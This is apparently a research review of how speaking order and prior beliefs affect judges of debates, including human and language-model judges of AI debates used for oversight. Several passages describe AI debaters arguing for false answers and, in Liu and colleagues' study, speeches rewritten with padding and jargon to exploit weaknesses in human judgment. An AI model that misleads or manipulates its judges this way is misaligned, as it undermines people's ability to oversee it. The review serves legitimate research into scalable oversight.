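Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider a judge who wants to know which side has more evidence when both have enough to fill their time. The judge can announce a random ranking of all possible arguments and declare whoever presents the higher-ranked one the winner. If one side has 32 examples and the other has 8, and each presents one, the side with 32 wins 80% of the time. Each debater does best by presenting its highest-ranked example whatever the opponent does, so speaking last would bring no benefit. The rule depends only on how many arguments each side has, so it would fail where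 a few strong ones should outweigh many weak ones.

Both of these judges commit to a rule beforehand. A judge who instead reaches the most reasonable verdict after hearing the evidence can still give the last speaker an advantage. In *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021) model a judge who fully understands that litigants choose their witnesses. Both litigants have access to the same witnesses, who can't lie. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that either litigant may prefer to present second but never first.

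In a simplified version of their example, an innocent defendant has one weak witness. A guilty defendant has the same witness, a second helpful one, and a third who proves guilt. If the defence goes first, the guilty defendant may present only the weak witness, and the prosecution can stay silent. The judge cannot tell the two defendants apart and, since guilt is more likely, convicts both. If the prosecution goes first, it can't rely on silence, because the guilty defendant could respond by calling the second witness and look like an innocent defendant who has both. The prosecution therefore has to present its proof when the defendant is guilty, and the innocent defendant goes free.

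This result depends on the litigants having the same witnesses. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020), in *The first and last word in debates*, found that a litigant may prefer to go first when their witnesses differ.

The effect of speaking last also depends on whether the second speaker adds information or blurs what the judge has already heard. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, compare the two in a model where debaters choose how much of the truth to reveal. In a zero-sum debate, the audience learns everything if the second speaker can only add information, because either debater can reveal the whole truth alone. If the second speaker can only obscure what the first has revealed, the audience learns nothing. Feature debate allows only additions, so it probably understates the danger of the last turn when debaters can confuse a judge.

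None of this explains why the human judges studied by Liu and colleagues were more accurate when the correct side spoke first. In feature debate, speaking first never helps. Kovařík and Carey mention in a footnote that some real debates might favour the first speaker through anchoring, where a first impression limits later changes of mind, or through the way the first speaker frames the question. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) predicts a first-mover advantage in a model where rivals offer different accounts of what causes what. The listener is more likely to accept the first account, which may also make them less receptive to later ones.

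## What psychology has found about the order of arguments

Psychologists have long asked whether the first argument or the last one sways people more. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale took up the question in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, some experiments from that period found primacy, others recency, and others no effect. Later researchers have mostly tried to work out which conditions produce each result. The best-known attempt is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992.

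### The belief-adjustment model

In the model, a person starts from their current belief in a claim and adjusts it for each new item of evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × strength

Strength runs from −1 for the strongest item against the claim to +1 for the strongest item in its favour. The weight is α × (old belief) for an item against the claim and β × (1 − old belief) for an item in favour. The parameters α and β, which normally lie between 0 and 1, measure the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. The same contrary item therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

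Suppose Ada makes a speech of strength +0.6 and Ben makes one of strength −0.6, before a judge whose belief in Ada's side starts at 0.50 and whose sensitivities are both 1. If Ada goes first, the judge rises to 0.80, then falls by 0.80 × 0.6 to 0.32. If Ben goes first, the judge falls to 0.20, then rises to 0.68. Equal and opposite evidence would leave a Bayesian judge at 0.50 in either order. Ben's speech divides the odds in Ada's favor by 4 when he opens and by 8.5 when he follows her.

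The gap between the two endings is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). In general, it equals the product of the two strengths and the two sensitivities, whatever the judge believed at the start. More rounds don't remove the gap. If both debaters keep making speeches of the same strength, the judge's credence settles into a cycle of about 0.71 after each of Ada's speeches and 0.29 after each of Ben's.

The effect of order should be small when either argument is weak. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) cites a mock-jury experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) that fits this prediction. Confidence in guilt was 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and 0.75 when the defence came first.

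The order of two arguments on the same side should not affect the judge's final belief. If Ada makes one speech of strength 0.6 and another of 0.2, the judge reaches 0.84 in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) makes the same prediction for auditors whose evidence all points one way.

This separates the model from base-rate neglect, which *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* uses to explain recency. A judge who halves the accumulated log-odds before adding each new argument would end at 0.80 after hearing Ada's 4:1 argument and then her 2:1 argument, but at 0.85 in the reverse order. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of judge apart by giving one debater two speeches in a row and reversing their order.

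A medical experiment allows a rough check of the model's arithmetic. Bergus and colleagues (1998) asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a patient had an infection. The average estimate started at 0.67. Among physicians who saw the history and examination first, it rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they saw the laboratory tests. Among those who saw the tests first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59. If each item's strength is measured by how much it moved the estimate when it came first, the model predicts final estimates of 0.51 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. Bayes' rule, applied to the same first steps, predicts 0.58 for both.

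So the model predicts one ending well but overshoots on the other. The order effect itself is also uncertain, because Heard and colleagues (2018) found none when they presented similar material in a different format. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Heard's team suspected that the original study had anchored the physicians by asking them for an initial estimate.

### One verdict or a running estimate

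Hogarth and Einhorn expected the effect of order to depend on when people state their belief. Someone who gives one verdict on a few simple items can start from the opening items and make a single adjustment for the rest, which favours the first items (primacy). Complex material is too much to hold in memory, so the person adjusts after each item, even if nobody has asked for a running estimate, and the last items gain weight. In a long series, people become less responsive to new items, which pushes towards primacy. They counted up to 12 items as short and 17 or more as long.

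| Conflicting evidence | One verdict at the end | A belief after every item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) compared the two ways of judging on the same criminal case. Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Those who gave a probability of guilt after every piece ended at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Those who read each side's evidence as a block and judged it as a whole showed no significant order effect.

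The case was complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, so the second group should have shown recency too. Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that the case may not have strained memory enough to produce it. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a block. Their average estimate of guilt was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. That gap could easily be due to chance, though a study of this size could also miss a modest recency effect.

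Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. When Qiao and Lagnado put these estimates into Bayes' rule, the results roughly matched people's step-by-step judgments in both orders. If people combined the evidence about correctly and still ended 19 points apart, the order probably changed how strong each piece seemed to them. In the belief-adjustment model, the error comes instead from how people combine the evidence.

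Other tests support parts of the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when items conflicted, and more of it when their values were further apart, as the product rule implies. Training people to understand the task did not remove the effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites newer work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often overweighted the latest outcome. But Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, describe mixed results among accountants. They add that most studies examined one variable at a time, which tests the model poorly because its predictions depend on combinations of variables.

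### Delays

LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) tested how timing changes the effect of order. They edited the transcript of a suit for damages over a defective vaporiser to put each side's material in one block. Order made little difference when people heard both blocks in one sitting and gave their opinion at once. When people heard the blocks a week apart and gave their opinion straight after the second, the second block had the advantage. When they heard the blocks back to back and gave their opinion a week later, the first block had the advantage.

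Miller and Campbell's explanation was that memory fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards. When people hear two speeches a week apart and judge them right after the second, they remember the second better. When they hear the speeches back to back and judge them a week later, they remember both about equally well, so any advantage of being heard first can affect their judgment.

A judge who reads a whole AI debate in one sitting and decides immediately is in the condition where Miller and Campbell found little effect of order. If the judge instead waits days for a reply and decides as soon as it arrives, the last speaker should have an advantage. Making the judge wait before deciding could favor the first speaker.

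### Mock juries and real lawyers

In American federal trials the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution replies. German law gives the defendant the last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested whether the order matters with a case about money missing from a company safe. Participants saw each of twelve items once and could not go back.

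Stetson University's *ORDER AS A FORM OF PERSUASION* (2022) quotes figures from the first study, which had 221 participants. When the incriminating evidence came first and the exculpating evidence last, 32% convicted, compared with 40% when the two alternated. That difference could be chance, but the estimated probability of guilt was also about 12 percentage points lower, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The second study, with 332 participants, added the reverse order. The conviction rate was about 25 percentage points higher when the incriminating evidence came last than when the exculpating evidence did. Even so, the experimental conditions explained only about 4% of the variation in estimated guilt.

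Engel and his co-authors asked about half the participants for a provisional verdict midway, expecting that an early commitment might favour primacy. Asking for one made no detectable difference to the recency effect. In the second study, about 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence midway leaned towards conviction, compared with 12% of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. By the end, the first group's average estimate of guilt was 53%, while the second group's was 64%.

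The researchers calculated from the evidence that the probability of guilt was above 99.9%. The order that moved people most towards conviction therefore brought them closest to the right answer.

Legal training does not seem to prevent the recency effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real Polish cases to 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half of a summary came last, by 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors, 0.08 among attorneys and 0.21 among laypeople. The differences between groups were not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out real differences. Participants read the summaries unsupervised, so they may not have kept to the order. A supervised repeat with students also found a recency effect.

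Here, contrary to Engel's result, participants who had rated the first half gave final ratings that leaned further towards the second half than did participants who had read the first half without rating it. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), as summarised by Engel and colleagues, also found that the way of judging mattered. Running estimates produced recency in every condition, while a single final judgment did so only when participants had received background information.

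Other experiments have found primacy. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier studies were too unlike a trial. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of witnesses and testimony, and found that earlier evidence had more influence. Stone (1969) found primacy even though his mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case, which counts against the idea that running judgments always favour the last speaker.

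An experiment by Insko (1962) may explain some of the disagreement. He varied whether each side's statement dealt with the opposing evidence or ignored it. Recency appeared when the first statement ignored that evidence and the second dealt with it. When jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, a first statement that dealt with the opposing evidence had the advantage over a second statement that ignored it. The side that answered its opponent gained in both cases, so Ada could protect herself by answering Ben's likely objections in her opening, if she can guess them.

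The first speaker can also gain by influencing the second. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) found that the defence's sentencing recommendation moved towards the prosecutor's earlier demand. The prosecutor's figure then reached the judge both directly and through the defence. Emily Spottswood (2015) argues that trials often favour whoever goes first, and proposes that a neutral person write the opening statement.

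Measured order effects are hard to find in competitive debating, even though tournaments produce many results under fixed speaking orders. In Monash Debating Review (2009), Paul-Erik Veel statistically analysed success at one Canadian parliamentary tournament. Even win rates by side would be hard to interpret there, because in the usual Canadian format the government side speaks both first and last. A government advantage could come from primacy, recency or the lack of any reply to its final speech.

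### From juries to AI debates

The finding most likely to carry over to AI debate is that asking people for a judgment after each piece of evidence encourages recency effects when the evidence conflicts. This pattern holds for doctors, mock jurors and legal professionals, although Stone's result is an exception. Nearly every speech in an AI debate contradicts the one before, so asking a judge for a credence after every turn may produce part of the shift in belief that researchers want to measure. Comparing these judges with a group that gives only a final verdict would show how much.

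Predictions for judges who give only a final verdict are much less certain. Engel's participants showed recency, Qiao and Lagnado's showed no clear effect, and Pennington's showed primacy. The belief-adjustment model doesn't resolve this disagreement, because its prediction depends on the number of items and it is unclear what counts as an item. Three rounds contain six speeches, which is a short series, but a judge who weighs every claim separately could easily face more than 17 items.

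Judges of written debates can also reread earlier speeches. This should weaken any recency effect caused by forgetting, so Engel's participants, who saw each item once, may have shown more recency than a judge with a transcript would. Rereading would do less to reduce the contrast effect in Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which depends on what the judge believed when the speech arrived. The results from the Polish professionals suggest that experience in weighing evidence may not help much either. Those professionals could follow everything in the case summaries, whereas a judge of AI debates often cannot check a late claim against the hidden text.

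These studies also did not pay participants for accuracy. Engel paid a flat €10, Qiao and Lagnado paid £1.50, and the Polish participants received nothing. Experimenters can pay debate judges for accuracy when the questions have known answers, but we cannot tell from these studies how much that would help.

Most of these experiments reordered fixed evidence, so they left out the last-mover advantage. In a sequential debate, the last speaker could benefit from both that advantage and recency. The first speaker may influence the second less than in court, because a debater rewarded only for winning in training has a strong incentive to stop drifting towards its opponent's position.

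## Human judges of AI debates

Most of the evidence on how human judges' beliefs change during a debate, and on whether speaking order affects them, comes from two experiments. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a credence after every round but did not compare speaking orders. When Liu and colleagues compared speaking orders, they found that people favoured the first speaker, but each judge gave only one verdict, at the end.

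### A credence after every round

In the experiment by Michael's group, the judge began by stating a prior. The judge could not read the story and so had almost no evidence at this point, and the prior was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The debaters then gave their opening speeches simultaneously. In each later round, the judge could first comment or ask questions, then debater A spoke, followed by debater B. After reading both speeches, the judge gave a new credence, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to continue.

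The simultaneous openings were a precaution against order effects. The group worried that whoever spoke first would frame the whole debate, and that a dishonest debater who spoke second could fit a false story around the honest debater's opening. They kept turn-taking for the later rounds because it made the argument easier to follow.

The judge's score for a debate was

log₂(final credence in the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue).

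Because of the logarithm, judges get the highest expected score by stating their real credence. The second term lowers the score with each round, so a judge who is 90% sure should continue only if another round is likely to make them about two percentage points surer. The scores counted towards a leaderboard and did not affect the judges' hourly pay. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. They served as both debaters and judges, and they learned the right answer after each debate.

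With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 4% of the time. Dishonest human consultants convinced the judge in only 40% of cases, so the judges did not simply believe whoever had spoken last. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0.

Debate judges gained an average of 0.09 bits of information per round, where moving from 50% to certainty in the right answer gains one bit. The average is low despite their 84% accuracy because a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who started every debate at 50%, always ended at 95% for one answer, and was right 84% of the time would gain 0.93 bits from each correct verdict and lose 3.32 from each mistake. The average gain would be 0.25 bits per debate, or 0.09 per round over 2.7 rounds. If the judge ended at 84%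 every time instead, the average gain would be 0.37 bits per debate.

Michael's group also ran 87 debates with the language model GPT-4 as both debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time and gained 0.00 bits per round. A judge who always claimed 95% confidence would also gain nothing at that accuracy. GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for the human debaters. The experiment is therefore much more informative about people judging skilled human debaters than about people judging AI systems.

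To measure calibration, the group sorted final verdicts by confidence into bands of ten percentage points and averaged the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. When the researchers included credences from earlier rounds, they found debate judges too cautious below 90% and too confident above it. Of the verdicts judges gave with at least 95% confidence, 88% were right.

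None of these figures would reveal a bias towards the last speaker. A judge biased towards debater B would be overconfident when favouring B and underconfident when favouring A, and these errors would largely cancel out in a calibration curve that pools both cases. The credences also don't separate the effects of the two debaters' speeches, because the judge gave them only after reading a pair of speeches.

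The experiment could still test the effect of speaking order. Debater B had the last word in every debate that went past the openings, and the researchers assigned the answers at random. If the last word brought no benefit, judges should have been about equally accurate whether A or B had the correct answer. Michael and colleagues did not split the debates this way when they compared accuracy and calibration, but they have released the debates, so other researchers could. With 154 debates, a difference in accuracy of about 12 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

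### Judges who stopped too soon

Michael and colleagues also reviewed the mistaken verdicts by hand. In 25% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after a swing in their belief. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations.

These percentages are shares of about 24 mistakes, so they represent roughly six and two debates. The error analysis also leaves out correct verdicts, so it is hard to say how risky early stopping is. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of all debates, stopping then would be no riskier than stopping later. Besides the two swings that preceded wrong verdicts, there may have been many more that preceded correct ones.

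Other faults were more common. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story in 46% of the mistakes, and the judge had missed one of the honest debater's clear arguments in 38%. A single debate could have several faults. A recency effect could explain the missed arguments if they tended to come early, but the researchers did not classify them by position.

### An advantage for the first speaker

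Liu's group used short detective mysteries with known solutions. One language-model debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 people in the final analysis each judged one debate without reading the original mystery. They had to open the six speeches in order and spend a short minimum time on each, but could go back to earlier ones. After the sixth speech they chose a side and rated their confidence. They earned $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict.

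The debates had three rounds. In the first, each side retold the events and stressed the facts that suited it, but accused no one. Each side made its accusation in the second round and rebutted the other's in the third, with no new evidence allowed.

The debaters took turns, but the second speaker had little chance to adapt to the first because the researchers planned the content of each speech in advance. They told the model to make its accusation without answering the other side, and to rebut a fixed statement of the opposing case rather than the opponent's actual words. This removes most of the last-mover advantage, so any effect of speaking order should come mainly from how people read the speeches.

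Overall, judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The gap was wider in the four debates that the researchers had not manipulated. The 72 judges of those debates were right 75% of the time when the accuser spoke first and 32% when the accuser spoke second, and the first speaker won 71% of their verdicts. This is a primacy effect, which the belief-adjustment model predicts for a single final verdict if the debates count as short and simple.

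In the other 64 debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by padding the argument or adding jargon. This shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The manipulated side won 59% of the verdicts in these debates and the first speaker won 58%, so speaking first appears to have helped about as much as the manipulation. The estimate for manipulation is much more reliable, though, because the researchers manipulated both sides of every story but never changed the speaking order within a story.

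### Four stories

The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which Liu and colleagues describe as a balanced speaking order. But comparing the two orders also means comparing different pairs of stories. If the first pair produced easier debates, judges would have been more accurate on it even with no effect of order.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Debate judges correct | Readers choosing the culprit | Language models correct |
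|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

The figures for debate judges cover the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The readers are visitors to a mystery website who read the full story. Their column gives the culprit's share of guilty votes, counting only votes for the two suspects in the debate. The last column shows how six language models judged the unmanipulated debates.

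Liu and colleagues report that chance alone would produce an order effect this large less than one time in 1,000. That calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent tests of speaking order, but there were only four stories, and every verdict on a given story had the same speaking order. If order had no effect and the researchers had randomly picked the two stories in which the culprit's accuser would go first, they would have picked the two with the highest accuracy one time in six, because there are six possible pairs. By that standard, the evidence for primacy is weak.

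The readers' votes suggest that the first two stories, in which the culprit's accuser spoke first, were not easier than the other two. On average, 68% of readers' votes went to the culprit in the first pair and 72% in the second. The trophy mystery was the easiest for readers, but only about half of the debate judges solved it, which a first-speaker advantage would explain.

However, a debate can be easier or harder to judge than its mystery is to solve. In the necklace story, the thief's pointed heels leave marks in a bedroom carpet. A reader has to notice this clue among many others, but in the debate, the debater accusing the thief points it out. In that debate, 29 of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. The briefcase story has hardly any physical evidence, and its judges mostly had to compare the manners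 and opportunities of two train porters. The gap between these two debates could therefore exist without any order effect.

The language models are a closer comparison in one respect, because they read the same debates as the human judges. They gave the right answer in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in 8 of 12 when that side spoke second. If the debates in the second pair had made a weaker case for the truth, the models should have done worse on them. But 24 verdicts is a small sample, and the models may have been biased toward the second speaker.

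A primacy effect seems likely but unproven, and its size is unknown. Because the speeches do not depend on the opponent's wording, researchers could easily improve the experiment by reversing the order of the two sides within each round and showing the new version to other judges. If the gap is really as large as 43 points, about 70 judges, split evenly between the two orders, would probably be enough to detect it.

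### Whether the two experiments conflict

Michael's group did not report an effect of speaking order, so their results cannot directly contradict Liu's, but they do limit how large such an effect could have been among their judges. Average accuracy was 84%, and debaters A and B had the correct answer about equally often. Even if judges had been right every time in one order, they would have been right 68% of the time in the other, a gap of 32 points. The researchers estimated that flawed questions capped accuracy at about 92.5%, which lowers the maximum gap to about 17 points. A gap as large as the one Liu and colleagues found in their unmanipulated debates was impossible, but a 10-point gap could easily have gone unnoticed.

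The two designs would probably also produce different order effects. Michael's judges stated a credence after every round, which encouraged recency in other experiments. They could resume a debate at any time, so hours or days may have separated some rounds, and a long gap between speeches also tends to favour the later one. Liu's judges read everything in one sitting and gave one verdict. Both results could therefore be right even if Michael's data turned out to show recency.

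Who decides when a debate ends also matters. Michael's judges could keep asking questions until they were satisfied, whereas Liu's had to decide after six speeches, even if they were still confused. If a first impression misled one of Michael's judges, an extra round gave the other debater a chance to correct it, and the debater could see from the judge's stated credence that a correction was needed. Michael's debaters also did not know which turn would be the last, which may have discouraged them from saving a dubious claim for it.

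The judges' incentives differed less than their pay might suggest. Liu's judges could earn an extra 11% for a correct verdict, while Michael's earned nothing extra for accuracy but competed on a leaderboard. Experience probably mattered more than incentives. Michael's judges included competitive debaters who received feedback after each debate, and the better half of them were right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged. Liu's participants judged only one real debate, after one practice debate, and those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

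### Other experiments with human judges

Two further studies were designed to examine judges' prior beliefs, but they measured belief only before and after the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), debaters A and B spoke in a fixed order for three rounds, and the judge asked questions after each round. The study collected 448 verdicts on debates about COVID-19.

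Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing the effect of argument order. They had debaters write simultaneously in each of three rounds, because a language-model judge in their earlier experiment had favored the second speaker. They then prepared two versions of each debate, swapping the order of the arguments in each round, which Liu's experiment did not do.

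Across the two versions combined, debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. These percentages correspond to 92 judges, or about 46 per version if the researchers divided them evenly. With groups that small, accuracy would have to differ by more than about 20 points between the two orders to be distinguishable from chance.

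## How a judge's prior beliefs affect what a debate can change

In most of the debates described so far, the judge began with little reason to prefer either answer. Judges of real disputes will often already have an opinion, and a strong one can keep the verdict from changing even if the judge weighs every argument correctly.

### Strong priors and biased readings

Suppose three judges read a three-round debate about the lighthouse keeper, and each round as a whole favours Ada's answer by 4:1. The neutral judge starts with a credence of 0.50 in Ada's answer. The sceptical judge has read a review that blamed the missing oil, and starts at 0.05. Both follow Bayes' rule and multiply their odds by four in every round. The biased judge also starts at 0.05, but treats each round as favouring Ada's answer by only 1.5:1 because it contradicts the review.

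| Judge | Prior | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sceptical | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Biased | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The sceptical judge moves exactly as far in log-odds as the neutral one, but still sides with Ben after two rounds only because of a strong prior. The biased judge has confirmation bias, so the prior changes how strong the evidence seems.

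Researchers can test for confirmation bias by converting judges' credences to log-odds and comparing the shifts of judges with different priors. If the judges agree on how strong the arguments are, Bayes' rule predicts equal shifts. A smaller shift among judges who started out opposed suggests confirmation bias but doesn't prove it, because someone who is 95% sure that the oil ran out may reasonably suspect Ada of misquoting the salvage crew. Software that verifies quotations removes some of the reason for that suspicion. Language models can also show confirmation bias. He et al. tested for it with the Martingale Score, which measures whether beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, and found that higher scores were associated with lower accuracy on questions with known answers.

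A strong prior can also hide a recency effect. In the earlier three-speech example, the judge who counted the last argument twice ended anywhere from 0.47 to 0.91, depending on the order. If that judge had started at 0.05, the range would have been 0.04 to 0.36, and Ben would have won in every order. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would show no order effect, even though the judge was just as biased.

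### Opposing beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange.

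| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct beliefs lost | Wrong beliefs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 25% | 49% |

"Correct beliefs lost" is a share of the judgments that started out right, and "wrong beliefs corrected" is a share of those that started out wrong. Both come from the study's counts of belief reversals.

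Debate raised each group's accuracy by about seven points. The paper's headline figure of 15.2% for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, not their gain from debate. About half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Judges corrected their mistakes about equally often in debate and consultancy, but they kept more of their correct beliefs in debate, most clearly in the mainstream group. That makes sense if judges tend to believe whichever adviser they hear, because in a debate someone also defends the correct belief. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer against a judge who had been right, the judge gave in 51% of the time. Mainstream judges gave in more often than sceptics (61% against 39%), perhaps because people who distrust official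 advice also distrust an AI consultant.

Mainstream judges who were wrong both times became more confident even after debate, but by 9.9 points, compared with 20.0 after consultancy. Sceptics who were right both times became 16.7 points more confident after debate and 10.4 after consultancy, so debate did better in both groups.

These results are weaker evidence about strong priors than the choice of topic suggests. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a judge's general outlook on COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would be right about a particular claim. The judge's initial confidence is probably a better measure of how strong the prior was. After debate, judges corrected 62% of the errors they had made with a confidence of up to 40, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. Both a rational judge and a judge with confirmation bias would show this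 kind of decline. The ratings can't distinguish the two, because when someone picks "true" with a confidence of 30, it doesn't mean they think the claim has a 30% chance of being true.

The choice of judges also weakens the comparison between protocols. All 68 people judged consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore been selected for their reasoning and had already practised judging. Accuracy beforehand was similar in both protocols, which suggests that the debate judges didn't know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

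### Unfamiliar scientific questions

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments on which most people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted those views, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements.

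The full study had 507 human participants, of whom 261 judged alone. The rise in accuracy mentioned above, from 41.3% to 57.6%, came from the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Chance would produce a change that large about 3% of the time, after correction for the number of tests. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, while the debate judges' rose from 58 to 68.

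The debate judges' reversals don't look like guessing, though the group started below 50% and could have gained almost nine points by guessing afresh. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 wrong judges and 18 of the 41 right ones switched, about what one would expect from people following an adviser who is right half the time.

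Judges who held the wrong general belief gained more from debate (24 points) than those who held the right one (9 points) because they had more mistakes to correct. The two groups corrected their mistakes at nearly the same rate, with 13 of 36 wrong answers corrected in the first group and 6 of 18 in the second. These numbers are small, but there is no sign that a mistaken general belief made a specific error harder to fix.

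The researchers also tested whether a debate changes beliefs on related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Because this figure is close to 57.6%, Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit transfers. That inference would be weak even with more judges, because nobody answered the related questions without reading a debate first.

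### Language models with and without assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models they expected to be weaker than the debater. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = .068). Three other proprietary models showed no significant change.

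The human judges and Claude differed less than these figures suggest. Both abandoned about 10% of their correct answers (17 of 162 for Claude and 4 of 38 for the human judges). Claude corrected a smaller share of its errors, 5 of 28, but it also had far more correct answers to lose. If the human judges had started at 85% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy to about 81%. At those rates, debate helps only groups that start below about 77%. This calculation assumes that better-informed judges would change their answers at the same rates, which they may not.

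Because the models already knew most of the answers, the researchers also assigned them beliefs. A system prompt told each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief and to "respond authentically from this perspective". After debate, Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed more, rising from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and falling from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one.

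This apparent confirmation bias has a simpler explanation. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so the debate showed which specific answer matched the judge's assigned view. A model that was only playing its part would play it more consistently afterwards. The final prompt also told judges to ignore their general knowledge, yet allowed them to change their minds for sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handled these competing instructions.

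The models' own mistakes are a useful comparison. The counts below come from the study's reversal rates and include most questions twice, once for each order of the arguments.

| Judge | Own errors corrected after debate | Errors under an assigned false belief corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 | 6 of 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 | 13 of 172 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 | 42 of 163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 | 40 of 191 |
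| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 | 12 of 186 |

Every model corrected its own errors at a higher rate than the errors it was assigned, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. The models made few errors of their own, and these may have concerned different questions from the assigned ones, so the exact rates mean little. Still, GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its own errors and 4% of the assigned ones, which is hard to explain if assigned beliefs behave like real ones.

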